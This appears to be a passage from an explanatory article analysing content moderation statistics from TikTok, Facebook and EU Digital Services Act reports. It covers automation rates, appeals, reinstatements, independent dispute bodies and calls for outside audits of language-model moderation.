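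TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, 87% of them through automation, and reinstated 8.36 million, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That is about one reinstatement for every 21 removals, or 4.8%, though some of the reinstated videos may have been removed in an earlier quarter.

| Figure | What it measures | Whose decisions | Area |
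|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, about 91% | Actions judged correct when people relabelled a sample | Reviewers and software | Worldwide |
| TikTok, 97.6% | Decisions confirmed by subsequent checks | Software only | EU |
| TikTok, 4.8% | Reinstated videos as a share of removed videos | Reviewers and software | Worldwide |

TikTok and Facebook measure different decisions in different ways, so TikTok's 97.6% does not show that its models are more accurate than Facebook's. The companies also moderate different content and may leave different shares of the hard decisions to people.

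Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows how much automation varies by type of content. It covers the first half of 2025, before most of the move to language models. Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other unpaid items in the EU, 81% of them automatically.

| Type of violation | Removals | Share automated |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99.4% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 93.6% |
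| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49.1% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 14.7% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11.1% |

Spam made up 56% of the automated removals. If 99% of the spam removals were correct but only 85% of the others, overall accuracy would still be 93%. A single accuracy figure for all automated removals mostly reflects spam, and the disputes over meaning that divide moderators hardly affect it. Automated removals also reflect more than a model's judgement. Facebook's software includes limits on how fast accounts can post and tools that find copies of content already known to break the rules, so some removals may only repeat a moderator's earlier decision.

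The standard templates have not made the platforms' reports comparable. The Danish centre examined eight social networks' reports for the second half of 2025 and found that YouTube mostly removed content, Facebook and X mostly suspended users, and TikTok mostly made content less visible. A 5% error rate would therefore affect users very differently on each platform. Snapchat put 91% of its decisions in an "other" category, and Facebook put 70% there.

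The rate at which a platform acts on reports can depend on whether notices or reported items are counted. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed content after 317 of 401 notices (79%) from trusted flaggers, organisations that national authorities have approved to report illegal content. These figures exclude notices that Meta could not assign to Facebook or Instagram. For the second half of the year, Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati calculates three actions per 100 reported items. Facebook may have become less responsive, but the two figures cannot show by how much because a single notice can list many items.

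### Appeals and reinstatements

When a platform reverses a decision on appeal, it has usually found a mistake that an internal sample might have missed. The appeal can also add context that the original reviewer or model lacked. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in the law's first two years. The eight networks in the Danish study receive up to 2.5 million moderation complaints a month.

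The number of reversals also depends on how many people appeal. If a platform never reverses a correct removal, the share of removals it reverses equals the share that are wrong, multiplied by the share of wrongly moderated users who appeal and the share of their appeals that succeed. If 9% of removals are wrong, 5% of those users appeal and 60% of their appeals succeed, the platform reverses 0.27% of its removals. A platform with the same success rate also reverses 0.27% if only 3% of its removals are wrong but 15% of the affected users appeal because the procedure is easier.

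Few appeals are weak evidence of few errors. Someone whose comment is removed may not think an appeal is worth the trouble, and someone whose post is shown to fewer people may not notice. The appeals procedure itself may also discourage users. The law firm Slaughter and May describes a preliminary finding by the European Commission that Meta had not given users a DSA-compliant way to challenge its decisions.

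Software may also decide the appeal. In *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (July 2026) reported that users whose accounts Meta's AI had deleted by mistake could often appeal only to more AI. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's assurance that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. If the same model decides both the case and the appeal with the same information, it will probably repeat its answer, so fewer decisions would be reversed even if the original decisions were no more accurate. By contrast, Wallace reports that during Brazil's 2026 election, Meta's listed measures included human review within two hours for automatic restrictions on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts.

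Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that such bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they resolved. The platforms' overall error rate could be much lower, because wrongly moderated users may be more likely than others to pursue a dispute. About half of disputes would be justified if 1% of decisions were wrong and those users were 100 times as likely to pursue one, or if 9% were wrong and they were ten times as likely.

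Overturned decisions are not always mistakes either. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, ruled against platforms in more than three-quarters of its decisions between November 2024 and August 2025. That figure includes cases the user won by default because the platform never sent the content, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*.

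Appeals also reveal more wrongful removals than missed violations, because nobody appeals when their own post is left up. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about content that a platform left up, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), but a reader has to care enough to bring one. A system like Bluesky's, which missed most of the unsafe posts in a random sample, could therefore receive few complaints from authors. Internal reversals also miss some errors, because Reddit's moderators could restore a comment that a bot had wrongly removed only if they looked at it.

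### The case for automation and the demand for outside checks

The companies' strongest argument is scale. Facebook and Instagram users produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content a quarter. If a reviewer makes 1,000 decisions a day, checking 200 billion pieces in a quarter would take more than two million reviewers working every day. Most content will therefore be checked by software or not at all, and even a model that makes more mistakes than a careful moderator may be better than no check.

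Speed matters most for scams, which can do their damage within minutes. Meta says one system stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another detected a stolen account from a combination of changes that would each have looked harmless to a reviewer, including a new location and a new password. Automation can also spare people from watching violence and abuse all day. That alone may justify a small loss of accuracy if a model can handle clear cases of graphic content.

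Language models may help most in languages with few reviewers, but their mistakes are also hardest to detect there. The Danish centre counted 2,961 Spanish-speaking moderators for Facebook and Instagram combined, but only three who spoke Estonian, two who spoke Latvian and one who spoke Maltese. A model could review far more Maltese posts than one person can. But if Meta used the same staff to check the model, it would have no second Maltese speaker to label the posts independently.

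The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, accepts much of the case for language models. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues responded to the March announcement as the Board's co-chairs. They wrote that if Meta's proposals meet their goals, the benefits could be significant, including fewer wrongful removals and better explanations. The Board also warned about bias, invented information, and difficulty with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and called for independent oversight during the transition.

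In October 2026 the Oversight Board began studying how companies can use language models in moderation while respecting human rights. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) invites evidence on how these models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, how they perform in languages with little training data, and how outsiders could audit them. The Board has not yet published findings.

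In April 2020, as platforms adopted automated moderation during the pandemic, the EFF argued that this automation should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. By July 2026, the EFF treated it as permanent in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026). In the second part of the article, York and McSherry argue that accountability must keep pace, beginning with leaked documents about errors by Meta's detector for terrorist content.

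Meta could answer many of the questions about its 13% figure without revealing how its models work. It would need to publish the numbers of wrongful removals and missed violations for reviewers and for the AI on the same posts, broken down by language and type of violation, and how often its experienced reviewers disagreed. The Oversight Board has had early, confidential access to the new system, so its study could be an outside check on the claim if Meta shares these numbers and lets the Board publish them.
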